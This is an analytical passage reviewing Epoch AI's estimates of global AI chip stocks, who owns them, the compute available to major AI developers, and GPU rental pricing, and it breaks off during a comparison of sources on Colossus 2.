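Blackwell is a better test because Epoch AI left the 15% gap in place. Rounding probably doesn't explain the gap, since 2.54 million GPUs would be about 5 million dies, not 6 million. The researchers may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, but that would explain only about half of the gap. The 300,000 surplus Hoppers represent roughly $9 billion, enough for about 220,000 of the 460,000 missing Blackwells at the model's prices. The rest of the gap could come from prices that are too high, because Epoch AI prices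 every Blackwell as part of a GB200 or GB300 system, although Nvidia also sells cheaper versions.

### Google's chips, through Broadcom's accounts

Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it has. It buys them from Broadcom, which helps design them and orders them from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Broadcom had about $20 billion in revenue from AI semiconductors in its 2025 fiscal year. According to its executives, custom processors made up about 65% of this, or $13 billion, and analysts attribute around 90% of that to Google. Google therefore spent about $12 billion on TPUs.

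There is no market price to divide this by, so Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs to make, from its silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, and then adds Broadcom's profit:

Price to Google = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

The TPUv7 costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make. Epoch AI puts Broadcom's margin between 50% and 65%, so a chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 to $14,300. Epoch AI's central estimate of the price is $12,000, which agrees with a report by The Information. Another research firm estimated $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money.

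The mix of models adds more uncertainty. Google's $12 billion would buy 2.9 million of the TPUv6e, at $4,100 each, or 1 million of the TPUv7. Epoch AI bases its estimate of the mix largely on conversations with experts and analysts, and in January 2026 it changed the mix and the margins after expert feedback. Its estimates of the number of TPUs and their cost rose by only 5% and 3%, but its estimate of their total computing capacity rose by 36%, because the new version had Google switching to more powerful models sooner. An estimate of the number of TPUs can therefore be nearly right while the estimate of their capacity in H100e is far off.

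### Amazon's chips, and a large correction

The largest known error in the database concerned Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million by the end of 2025. On February 5, 2026, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI adopted that number in March. The first estimate was 1.8 times Amazon's figure, outside the 1.5-fold range typical of the database's intervals.

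The researchers started from two Amazon campuses built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, where they estimate that about a million Trainium2 chips were running at the end of 2025. To get a total, they guessed what share of all Trainium2 chips those campuses held. A total of 2.5 million implies a share of about 41%, but if Amazon's figure and the site estimates are both correct, the real share was about 74%. The error probably came from that guess rather than from the satellite images.

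Epoch AI still has little evidence on Amazon's chips other than the Trainium2. It leaves out the Trainium3, which Amazon released in December 2025, and estimates 2024 deliveries of the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips at between 200,000 and a million. The older chips have about 30% of the Trainium2's speed, so even a million would make up only around 20% of the capacity of Amazon's own chips.

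### Huawei and the smaller chipmakers

Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and relies on other analysts' estimates, which differ. SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 653,000 of the faster 910C for 2025. The investment firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 Ascend chips in total, though it may have counted only those made entirely in China.

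Epoch AI gives the most weight to SemiAnalysis's estimate because it is the most detailed. Epoch AI's own estimate is 200,000 of the 910B and 600,000 of the 910C, or 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. This interval is too narrow to reflect the disagreement among sources. At the same speeds per chip, Bernstein's numbers come to about 390,000 H100e, and a total of 200,000 chips would come to at most about 150,000 H100e.

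Cambricon's chip sales are better documented than the speed of its chips. Its annual report lists 117,436 chips sold in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about 110,000 of them to the company's main AI chip, the Siyuan 590. There is little public information about that chip's speed, and Epoch AI uses a figure from a single article. Each chip counts as 0.26 H100e by that figure, so the year's sales add only about 29,000 H100e to the world total.

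AMD doesn't regularly report revenue from its AI GPUs separately from that of its ordinary server processors. It disclosed that the GPUs brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but for the second quarter of 2025 Epoch AI had to assume a range of $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion.

The database omits Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's Gaudi and chips from startups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI believes that these chips together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity, but it describes most of its research on these companies as limited.

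### Checking sales against the supply of parts

Manufacturers can't ship more AI chips than the supply of parts and packaging allows. Epoch AI's AI Chip Components database tracks three of these inputs for 2024 and 2025: advanced silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and CoWoS, the TSMC process that joins the silicon and memory in one package.

To estimate the share of each component's supply that AI chips use, Epoch AI multiplies its sales estimates by the parts each chip needs, assigns those parts to the earlier quarter when manufacturers used them, and divides by the total supply. It estimates the supply of wafers from TSMC's revenue, CoWoS packaging from reports of monthly capacity, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from suppliers' disclosures and market shares. It finds that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM by value, but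 only about 12% of its advanced silicon.

The silicon result barely tests the sales-based estimate, since the chipmakers could have sold several times as many chips without running out of wafers. CoWoS and HBM set a much tighter limit. If the supply estimates are right, the four companies' combined production was at most about 11% above the sales-based estimate. This check is only partly independent, however, because the numerator comes from the sales database itself. An error at one of the smaller companies also wouldn't show up in the combined total if the others used most of the supply.

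Packaging data can be more useful for a single chip model. In February 2025, a year before Amazon's disclosure, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that 1.1 million Trainium2 chips would be made that year. Added to the 300,000 or so that Epoch AI estimates were delivered in 2024, the forecast fits Amazon's 1.4 million far better than the estimate of 2.5 million did.

### The world total

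When Epoch AI launched the sales database, it put the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the release to January 8, 2026. Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of 2025 is about 20 million, including more than 10 million sold that year. Chipmakers sold roughly 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, which accounts for most of the difference between the two totals. Corrections to the TPU and Trainium figures largely canceled out, since the TPU correction added as many as 1 million H100e and the Trainium correction removed about 700,000.

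In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If sales for the whole of 2026 grew at that rate, they would be at least 25 million H100e, bringing the total to about 45 million by the end of the year.

Epoch AI's data center figures lead to a similar estimate. The 96 sites in the data would hold about 19 million H100e if they all had as much computing capacity per megawatt as Abilene. If they account for 46% of the world total, as Epoch AI estimates, that total would be about 41 million. Both estimates are rough, and they are not independent because both depend on the sales database.

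### Sold, running and retired

Nvidia records revenue when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, which is often a server manufacturer. The server still has to be built, shipped, installed and connected before the chips do any work. Assuming a delay of one quarter, Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025.

Because sales are growing so fast, the estimate depends heavily on the length of the delay. About 13 million H100e would have been running if the delay were two quarters, and about 18 million if it were five weeks.

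CoreWeave's investor presentations from early 2025 indicate a gap of three months between buying GPUs and earning revenue from them. By the end of the year, according to its management, the company was installing more than 50,000 GPUs within weeks of getting access to a data center. Epoch AI therefore assumes a delay of about five weeks for CoreWeave in late 2025, and estimates that it had 781,000 H100e in operation out of 852,000 purchased. By this estimate, 8% of its chips were waiting to be installed, compared with 20% in the worldwide estimate. CoreWeave specializes in installing GPUs quickly, so it may not be typical.

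The total leaves out chips that Nvidia hasn't sold yet. At the end of 2025, Nvidia held inventory worth $21 billion, about 30% of a quarter's sales.

The sales database doesn't subtract chips that have failed or that owners have retired. This probably has little effect on the total so far. Nvidia's compute revenue for the year to January 2023 was $11.3 billion. If customers had spent all of it on A100s at $10,000 each, they would have bought about 360,000 H100e, less than 2% of the stock at the end of 2025. Adding everything Nvidia sold the following year keeps the share below 10%. The effect will grow if large fleets of H100s reach the end of their lives while sales growth slows.

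### Assigning the chips to owners

To estimate who owns these chips, Epoch AI divides each chipmaker's sales among its customers. It assigns all TPUs sold through 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia's sales are harder to divide because it doesn't disclose each customer's share. It does disclose that large cloud companies account for about half of its data center revenue, and Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how much each company buys.

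| Company | Share of Nvidia's data center revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI's assumption for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% |

Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's sales for 2025 because of Meta's capital spending. If the share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia chips would have been a shrinking part of Meta's budget in a year when AI was driving that budget up. Epoch AI also assumes that large buyers like Meta pay 5–10% less than other customers, which gets them about 3–6% more chips per dollar than the market average.

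For xAI, the researchers instead use data center capacity to estimate about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. That number covers chips in operation, while most of the others cover chips sold, so the comparison slightly understates xAI's total.

Using this method, Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google was the largest owner, with about 5 million H100e, or 25% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Nearly 4 million of that came from TPUs, so Google's lead depends on the Broadcom calculation, in which the mix of TPU models is uncertain.

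Estimates of the five companies' share of world capacity also depend on what Nvidia meant by its terms. For most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about half of its data center revenue to "large cloud service providers". Epoch AI takes this to exclude Meta, which doesn't rent out computing, and so attributes nearly 60% of that revenue to the five companies. In early 2026, Nvidia said that its top five "cloud providers and hyperscalers" accounted for a little over 50%, which Epoch AI interprets as a real fall in their share of the revenue. If Nvidia's earlier figure already included Meta, the five companies' share of world capacity would be up to 7 percentage points lower. An Epoch AI newsletter gives their share of capacity as about two-thirds, up from about 60%, so the increase is more certain than the exact level.

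Attribution will become harder from 2026, because Broadcom has started selling TPUs to buyers other than Google. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth, and Epoch AI estimates that the gigawatt of capacity planned for 2026 would amount to about 600,000 TPUv7s.

### Three estimates of China's share

Epoch AI has published three very different estimates of how much of the world's AI computing capacity China has.

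| Database | What it measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU Clusters | Known clusters in May 2025, by location | about 75% | 15% |
| AI Chip Imports | Computing capacity delivered since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% |
| AI Chip Owners | Chips sold through 2025, by owner | over 70% for five companies alone | just over 5% |

The gap between 15% and 5% exists partly because the two sources use different units. Pilz and colleagues calculate country shares from 16-bit performance, while the ownership data are in H100e, which widens the American lead (section 3). Converting the cluster data to H100e would reduce China's share to about 10%.

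The two databases also measure shares of different totals. Google's TPUs are mostly missing from the cluster data, so they make up 2% of the performance in that database but about 20% of the world total in the sales data. Raising their share of the cluster data to 20% would reduce China's share by another 2 percentage points, to about 8%.

The difference in dates matters less. Epoch AI's totals and growth rate imply that chipmakers had sold about 10 million H100e worldwide by March 2025. Recorded sales to China were about 700,000 of that, or 7%, so China's recorded share fell by only one or two percentage points during the rest of the year.

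Counting chips by owner instead of location changes little for China, because Epoch AI considers it likely that most chips owned by Chinese companies are in China. It matters more for the United States. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI together owned about 78% of world capacity, while 72% was located in the United States, according to customs and production records. The difference is consistent with American companies also building data centers abroad.

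In a note that charts the cluster data, the Federal Reserve (2026) describes the Chinese figures as lower-bound estimates. That is reasonable for the amount of computing capacity in China, but China's share could still be below 15%, because the dataset also leaves out most of the capacity in other countries.

### Smuggled chips

The ownership data leave out chips that reached China in violation of American export controls. The recorded total for China at the end of 2025 was about 1.1 million H100e, mainly from legally sold Nvidia chips (about 400,000) and Huawei chips (about 710,000).

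Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought another 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nvidia's sales figures already include these chips, so the world total stays the same, but China's share rises from 5–6% to about 9% (7% to 14% across the interval). This is close to the adjusted cluster figure of 8%, although the cluster data may already include some smuggled chips.

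The researchers estimated the amount in two ways. One starts with indictments and news reports about chips leaving legitimate supply chains. These allegations add up to about 282,000 H100e, and nearly 90% of that comes from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer GPUs in its data centers than it had imported.

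The researchers then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of all smuggling, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave an estimate of 530,000 H100e. The detection rate is the largest source of uncertainty, and Epoch AI gives its 90% interval as 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a footnote.

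The other approach starts with sellers inside China. It multiplies the estimated number of sellers by how many chips each one sells per year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000, and adds an allowance for buyers who don't use middlemen. This gave 700,000 H100e.

Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, which narrowed the interval. The narrower interval is justified if the estimates' errors are independent, but the evidence for both includes some of the same cases, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

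Earlier estimates are lower than Epoch AI's but compatible with it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Using a model, CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is 169,000, and the two intervals overlap almost completely. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figures to 2025 and reached a cumulative total of 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

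Trade statistics provide separate evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the missing $3.2 billion was spent on AI servers like those in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, it would have bought about 200,000 H100e. That is below the lower end of Epoch AI's interval, but it covers only one route. The discrepancy also suggests that Chinese customs records include some smuggled chips, which would help explain why the estimate based on them, about 10%, is higher than the one based on recorded sales.

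Chinese companies rent computing capacity in other countries, which American export controls generally allowed as of early 2026. None of the three databases counts this capacity as China's. Oracle, for example, rents capacity to ByteDance, reportedly from data centers outside China, and Epoch AI counts those chips as Oracle's.

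## Estimating how much compute each AI developer uses

OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in Epoch AI's ownership data because they rent nearly all of their chips. Sometimes they rent through two companies. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes deals in which a hyperscaler rents a cluster from a smaller cloud company and passes the capacity on to an AI developer.

Google and Meta don't publish how many of their chips go to their AI laboratories, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, so the laboratories' compute is hard to estimate. Google also rents chips to outside customers, and Meta uses many of its own to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

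Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates the capacity available to these four developers and to SpaceXAI, as xAI has been called since SpaceX bought it. The database, launched on September 9, 2026, doesn't yet cover Chinese developers, largely because the researchers know the American industry better. It counts a chip as used if the developer can run work on it, even if the chip is sometimes idle.

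### OpenAI's power capacity

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its total capacity over several years: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI first adjusts the 2025 figure for three uncertainties. Rounding could hide up to 50 megawatts in either direction. There is a 10% chance that OpenAI meant facility power, in which case the IT power would be lower (section 1). OpenAI's own count could also be wrong, and the researchers allow for a true value between 10% lower and 20% higher. With the middle value of each factor, the calculation is:

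1,900 MW × 0.99 × 1.04 = about 1,950 MW of IT power

The 90% interval is 1,441 to 2,291 megawatts.

Epoch AI then estimates which chips used that power. OpenAI relied mainly on Nvidia GPUs through 2025 and reportedly rents them on contracts lasting several years, so Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI kept its older chips and added new ones each year. Epoch AI divides each year's added power among GPU models in proportion to the total power draw of the units of each model that Nvidia sold about one quarter earlier. For example, if Nvidia sold a million GPUs that draw 1,500 watts each and a million that draw 1,000 watts each, 60% of the added power would go to the first model.

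The researchers then convert each model's power to H100e, much as they do for data centers (section 4). The result is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

A megawatt can power about 690 H100e of Hopper GPUs or 1,210 H100e of GB200s, so the estimate depends on the mix of GPU models. OpenAI's estimated capacity grew by about 1,020 H100e for each megawatt added in 2025, which implies that Blackwell GPUs used roughly 60% of the new power. A longer delay between sale and installation would mean fewer Blackwells. According to Epoch AI, uncertainty about the delay alone could make the estimate 17% lower or 16% higher. The method also assumes that OpenAI received the same mix as Nvidia's average customer, so the estimate is too low if OpenAI's cloud partners got Blackwells early.

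### Checking the estimate against OpenAI's spending

News reports put OpenAI's cloud computing bill at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. A bill for a whole year doesn't directly show capacity on December 31, because a growing company spends more in December than in January. The researchers therefore estimate the yearly rate of spending at the end of each year. With steady growth, OpenAI's rate would have been about $10 billion at the end of 2024 and $24 billion at the end of 2025. They then convert it to capacity:

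H100e = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

| End of year | Estimate from power | Estimate from spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The power and spending estimates differ by 6% for 2025, but for 2024 the spending estimate is 32% higher. Epoch AI considers them reasonably consistent because their intervals overlap, and prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its capacity directly. However, the power estimates imply that OpenAI's capacity grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, while the spending estimates imply 3.2-fold growth.

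The close match for 2025 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI meant IT power partly because this reading agrees better with the spending estimate. If OpenAI meant facility power, the power estimate could be as low as about 1 million H100e.

Nvidia's annual report provides a looser check. It says that an "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI usually describes itself, contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. An estimate of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI would be about 13% of all the computing power Epoch AI thinks Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. That share is consistent with the report's description, but a much smaller or larger one would be too.

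### Anthropic: a bill and a rival's memo

For the end of 2024, there is no public power figure for Anthropic, so Epoch AI relies on its reported cloud bills of $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025. Steady growth between them would put the rate of spending at the end of 2024 at about $4 billion a year. The researchers think it more likely that growth sped up during 2025, which lowers the rate to $3.58 billion. They assume a price of $1.95 per H100e-hour:

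$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) = about 209,000 H100e

The 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000. Uncertainty about the price contributes about as much to its width as uncertainty about the spending. At $1.51 an hour, the low end of the researchers' price range, the same spending would buy 271,000 H100e, and at $2.52 it would buy 162,000.

The evidence conflicts on how much compute Anthropic had relative to OpenAI in 2025. In a memo to investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of the year, about 75% of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's reported spending for the year was 42% of OpenAI's.

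Epoch AI uses the memo for its main estimate, but allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts because OpenAI was describing a competitor. It assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips took about 52% of the power, at 754 H100e per megawatt, and that Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs took the rest, at 977. The blended rate is 865:

1,377 MW × 865 H100e per MW = 1.19 million H100e

The 90% interval is 842,000 to 1.72 million. The 52% may be too low, because if Anthropic uses all the Trainium2 chips that Epoch AI estimates are at Amazon's campuses in Indiana and Mississippi, those chips alone would take about 64% of its power. Using 64% would reduce the total by only about 4%, so the result depends much more on the memo than on the mix of chips.

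If Anthropic's capacity had matched its share of spending, it would have been about 730,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that the two Amazon campuses gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000, which would leave at most 230,000 for all the Nvidia GPUs and TPUs it rents elsewhere. The spending ratio therefore probably understates Anthropic's capacity at the end of the year.

The researchers suggest several explanations for the conflict. Trainium2 does less computing per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell, but this explains little, because Anthropic still has 68% of OpenAI's capacity in H100e, compared with about 74% in megawatts. Late growth and cheaper chips could explain more. Anthropic reportedly spent around $3 billion on computing in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $12 billion. If it had 1.19 million H100e by then, it was paying at most $1.15 per H100e-hour, while OpenAI's power and spending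 figures imply about $1.60. Such a discount is plausible for a fleet with so many Trainium chips and TPUs, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed its prices. The two companies' accounting may also differ.

OpenAI was writing to its investors, so it had a reason to make its lead over Anthropic look large. If it underestimated Anthropic's power for that reason, the true figure is even further from the spending ratio, which makes the conflict larger.

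Anthropic's growth is also uncertain because the estimates for the two years rely on different methods. They imply that its compute grew 5.7-fold in 2025, but the increase would be 3.5-fold if the company had ended the year with 730,000 H100e.

### What an hour of GPU time costs

Several companies publish indices of GPU rental prices. Most of these indices measure short rentals, but AI developers mainly sign long contracts. SemiAnalysis divides the market into rentals of up to three months, contracts of three months to about three years, and contracts of four or five years. AI developers dominate the longest contracts, which often cover clusters of at least 50 or 100 megawatts.

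Silicon Data (2025) launched a daily H100 index in May 2025, using 3.5 million prices from rental platforms and adjusting for differences between server configurations. According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, the index measures hourly on-demand rental prices at neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in GPUs) and excludes hyperscalers. CF Benchmarks also uses on-demand prices, which it collects automatically from providers and marketplaces.

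Ornn, a startup, builds its compute index from completed trades instead of advertised prices, which nobody may be paying. *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports the companies' claim that this was the first compute index built only from recorded transactions. But futures based on the index would track spot prices (prices for immediate use), which can move much faster than the cost of a developer's whole fleet. Ornn's index price for a B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later, according to the investor Tunguz.

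Two other sources are closer to what developers pay. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers, sellers and cloud companies every month about one-year H100 contracts and checks the answers against transactions, including some it arranges itself. Compute Desk (2026) bases its indices on private deals for large amounts of reserved capacity and says it verifies them. Both companies sell pricing data, and outsiders can't inspect the underlying deals.

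The price depends heavily on the type of contract. The table shows hourly H100 prices from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The composite index is an average of prices from many providers, weighted toward hyperscalers, and for the H100 it also includes the contract survey.

| Period | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
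| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |

At the composite price of $3.91, Anthropic's spending at the end of 2024 would have bought about 105,000 H100e, half of Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI chose a price of $1.95, which is close to the one-year contract price.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the middle of the one-year range rose from $1.70 to $2.35, or 38%, while the composite index fell slightly. SemiAnalysis explains that providers seldom change their on-demand prices, so when demand rises, the chips sell out before prices go up. The advertised price is then a poor guide to the cost of getting more capacity.

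Long contracts are normally cheaper per hour because the customer commits to years of payments, often pays partly in advance, and rents enough chips to negotiate. The cloud company can also use the contract to borrow money for the hardware. The contract price stays fixed while market prices change, so a developer's average cost depends on when it signed each contract. This may help explain the gap between the two OpenAI estimates for 2024. The power estimate would be right if OpenAI paid about $3 per H100e-hour, which is well above the one-year price in late 2024 but within the range for the second half of 2023.

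Even large buyers don't always get a low price. SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October 2026 for $920 million a month, according to Epoch AI, which assumes they are Blackwells worth about 280,000 H100e. On that assumption, Google will pay about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Epoch AI's central estimate of what Meta paid for rented capacity at the end of 2025 is $1.34 per H100e-hour. Applying Meta's price to Google's payments would give an estimate of 940,000 H100e, more than three times Epoch AI's figure.

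American regulators are also concerned about the quality of these prices, because exchanges want to sell futures based on them. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) describes a market in which companies set most prices in private deals and a few large participants may be able to influence them. In November, UDN's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫* cited a Financial Times report that the CFTC had delayed approval, so US trading would start in early 2027 at the earliest.

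### Laboratories inside larger companies

For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the 4.98 million H100e that it estimates Google owned at the end of 2025, and assumes that 69% were installed and running. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. DeepMind's share is then:

(50% × 35% of cloud capacity) + (50% × 57% of internal capacity) = 46%

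This gives 1.58 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.01 million to 2.55 million. The 35% and 57% are largely guesses, and they are the main reason for the wide interval.

The cloud figure covers businesses that use Gemini, Google's main AI model, through Google Cloud. The researchers think this use took less than 1 million H100e, partly because they believe Google sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic, which probably used less than 1 million H100e for all its inference. An error in the Anthropic estimate could therefore affect the DeepMind estimate.

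The internal figure draws on a line in the accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet, that consists mainly of shared AI research. That line came to $16.76 billion in 2025, compared with OpenAI's research and development budget of $19 billion. This suggests that DeepMind's research was on a similar scale, but the Alphabet figure also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy.

SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40% of Google's compute. Epoch AI points out that this estimate is hard to reconcile with Google's statement. If half of the capacity goes to the cloud business and 40% to training, only 10% is left for Gemini's consumer products, search, advertising and everything else.

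The calculation for Meta is similar. Of the 2.31 million H100e that Meta owned, about 1.72 million were running, and Epoch AI assigns 52% of those to Meta Superintelligence Labs. It adds 91,000 H100e for rented capacity, for a total of 996,000 H100e (606,000 to 1.64 million). The total depends most on the 52% share, which the researchers describe as "vibe-sy". Their evidence for it includes offhand remarks on a podcast that recommendation systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs in mid-2025.

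Meta has said that most of its 2025 capital spending would go to its core business. The laboratory could still receive more than half of the AI spending, because Meta's capital spending also pays for things other than AI. Suppose, for instance, that AI took 70% of the total and the core business took 51%. If all the non-AI spending went to the core business, recommendation systems would account for only 21% of the total, which is 30% of the AI spending, and the laboratory would get the other 70%.

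SpaceXAI is the easiest of the five to estimate, because SpaceX's disclosures support the chip counts at its two Colossus sites. About 554,000 H100e were running there at the end of 2025. The main uncertainty is whether part of Colossus 2's second phase, another 278,000 H100e, had also started. Epoch AI puts the probability at 33%. Including rented capacity and smaller sites, the median estimate is 635,000 H100e. The Epoch AI post that launched the database gives 615,000, with a slightly lower interval.

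| Developer | End of 2024, H100e | End of 2025, H100e | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 0.59–0.79 million |

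OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is too small to be reliable, since DeepMind's interval contains OpenAI's. DeepMind's estimated growth also depends largely on an assumption about its share of Google's compute. The researchers had no figures for how Google divided its compute in 2024, so they used a share of 44%, almost the same as in 2025. The near-fourfold increase in DeepMind's capacity therefore reflects the growth of Google's whole fleet. If Google gave DeepMind a much larger share in 2025 than before, these estimates would not show it.

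### Models that cloud companies host

Customers can also use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. The cloud company runs the model on its own chips and shares the revenue with the developer. Epoch AI follows each developer's accounting when deciding whether to count those chips as the developer's compute, which is a matter of definition.

Before 2026, when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, OpenAI received 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the chips. Epoch AI therefore leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total. When other companies sell access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic records all of the revenue as its own and pays for the computing, so its total includes the chips used for those sales.

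Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's sales through cloud partners from the $360 million that Anthropic reportedly paid them as their share of revenue in 2025. If the partners kept 20–40% of what customers paid, these sales were between $900 million and $1.8 billion. Epoch settles on about $1 billion, out of Anthropic's total revenue of $4.5 billion. Since most of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and training, Epoch concludes that models hosted by these partners used only about 10% of Anthropic's compute.

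Counting the excluded chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%. Using the same rule for both companies would widen the gap between them. Anthropic has 68% as much compute as OpenAI in the published estimates. That falls to about 62% if chips used for hosted models are left out of both totals, and to 55% if they are included in both and add the full 25% to OpenAI's.

Whether to count Microsoft's chips as part of a developer's compute depends on the question. They belong in an estimate of how much computing goes into running the developer's models, but not in an estimate of what it could use for training, because the developer can't move them from serving customers to research. OpenAI stopped receiving a share of Microsoft's revenue from these services in April 2026, which weakens the case for counting the chips as OpenAI's, although they still run its models.

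### The developers' share of world compute

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of Epoch AI's estimate of 16 million running worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 11%, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18%.

The world total depends on how long installation takes (section 5). Epoch AI estimates that with a delay of two quarters instead of one, only about 12 million H100e would have been running, slightly fewer than the figure in section 5. A longer delay also means fewer working chips at Google and Meta, and fewer Blackwells at OpenAI. With Epoch AI's values for a two-quarter delay, the five developers' total falls to about 5.4 million, or 45% of the world total. The share is therefore less sensitive to the delay than the world total is. Adjusting only the world total would put the share at 51%.

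The share depends more on how Google and Meta divide their chips. With the other three developers at their medians, it would be 48% if Google and Meta were both at the top of their intervals and 32% if both were at the bottom. This supports the conclusion in Epoch AI's May 2026 newsletter that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The newsletter suggests that the rest went to recommendation systems, smaller developers of language models, companies running downloadable models, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

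The shares have probably changed since then. Anthropic leases Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. The lease moved at least 280,000 H100e from SpaceXAI to Anthropic, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate of all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2024.

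## How far the sources agree

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the best site for comparing these methods, because almost every kind of source covers it. Analysts have counted its chillers and turbines in satellite images, Elon Musk has posted GPU counts, and SpaceX, which went public in mid-2026, must now file reports with US securities regulators. Investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus, so the filings are the closest thing to a reference value, although they use SpaceX's own definitions.

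### Colossus 2 before the filings

The earliest estimate came closest to the figures SpaceX later published. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, SemiAnalysis, 2025) counted 119 air-cooled chillers at the site as of August 22, 2025, and put the cooling capacity at roughly 200 megawatts, enough for about 110,000 GB200 GPUs. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a draft prospectus from June 1, 2026, listed the first cluster at about 110,000 GB200s and 210 megawatts.

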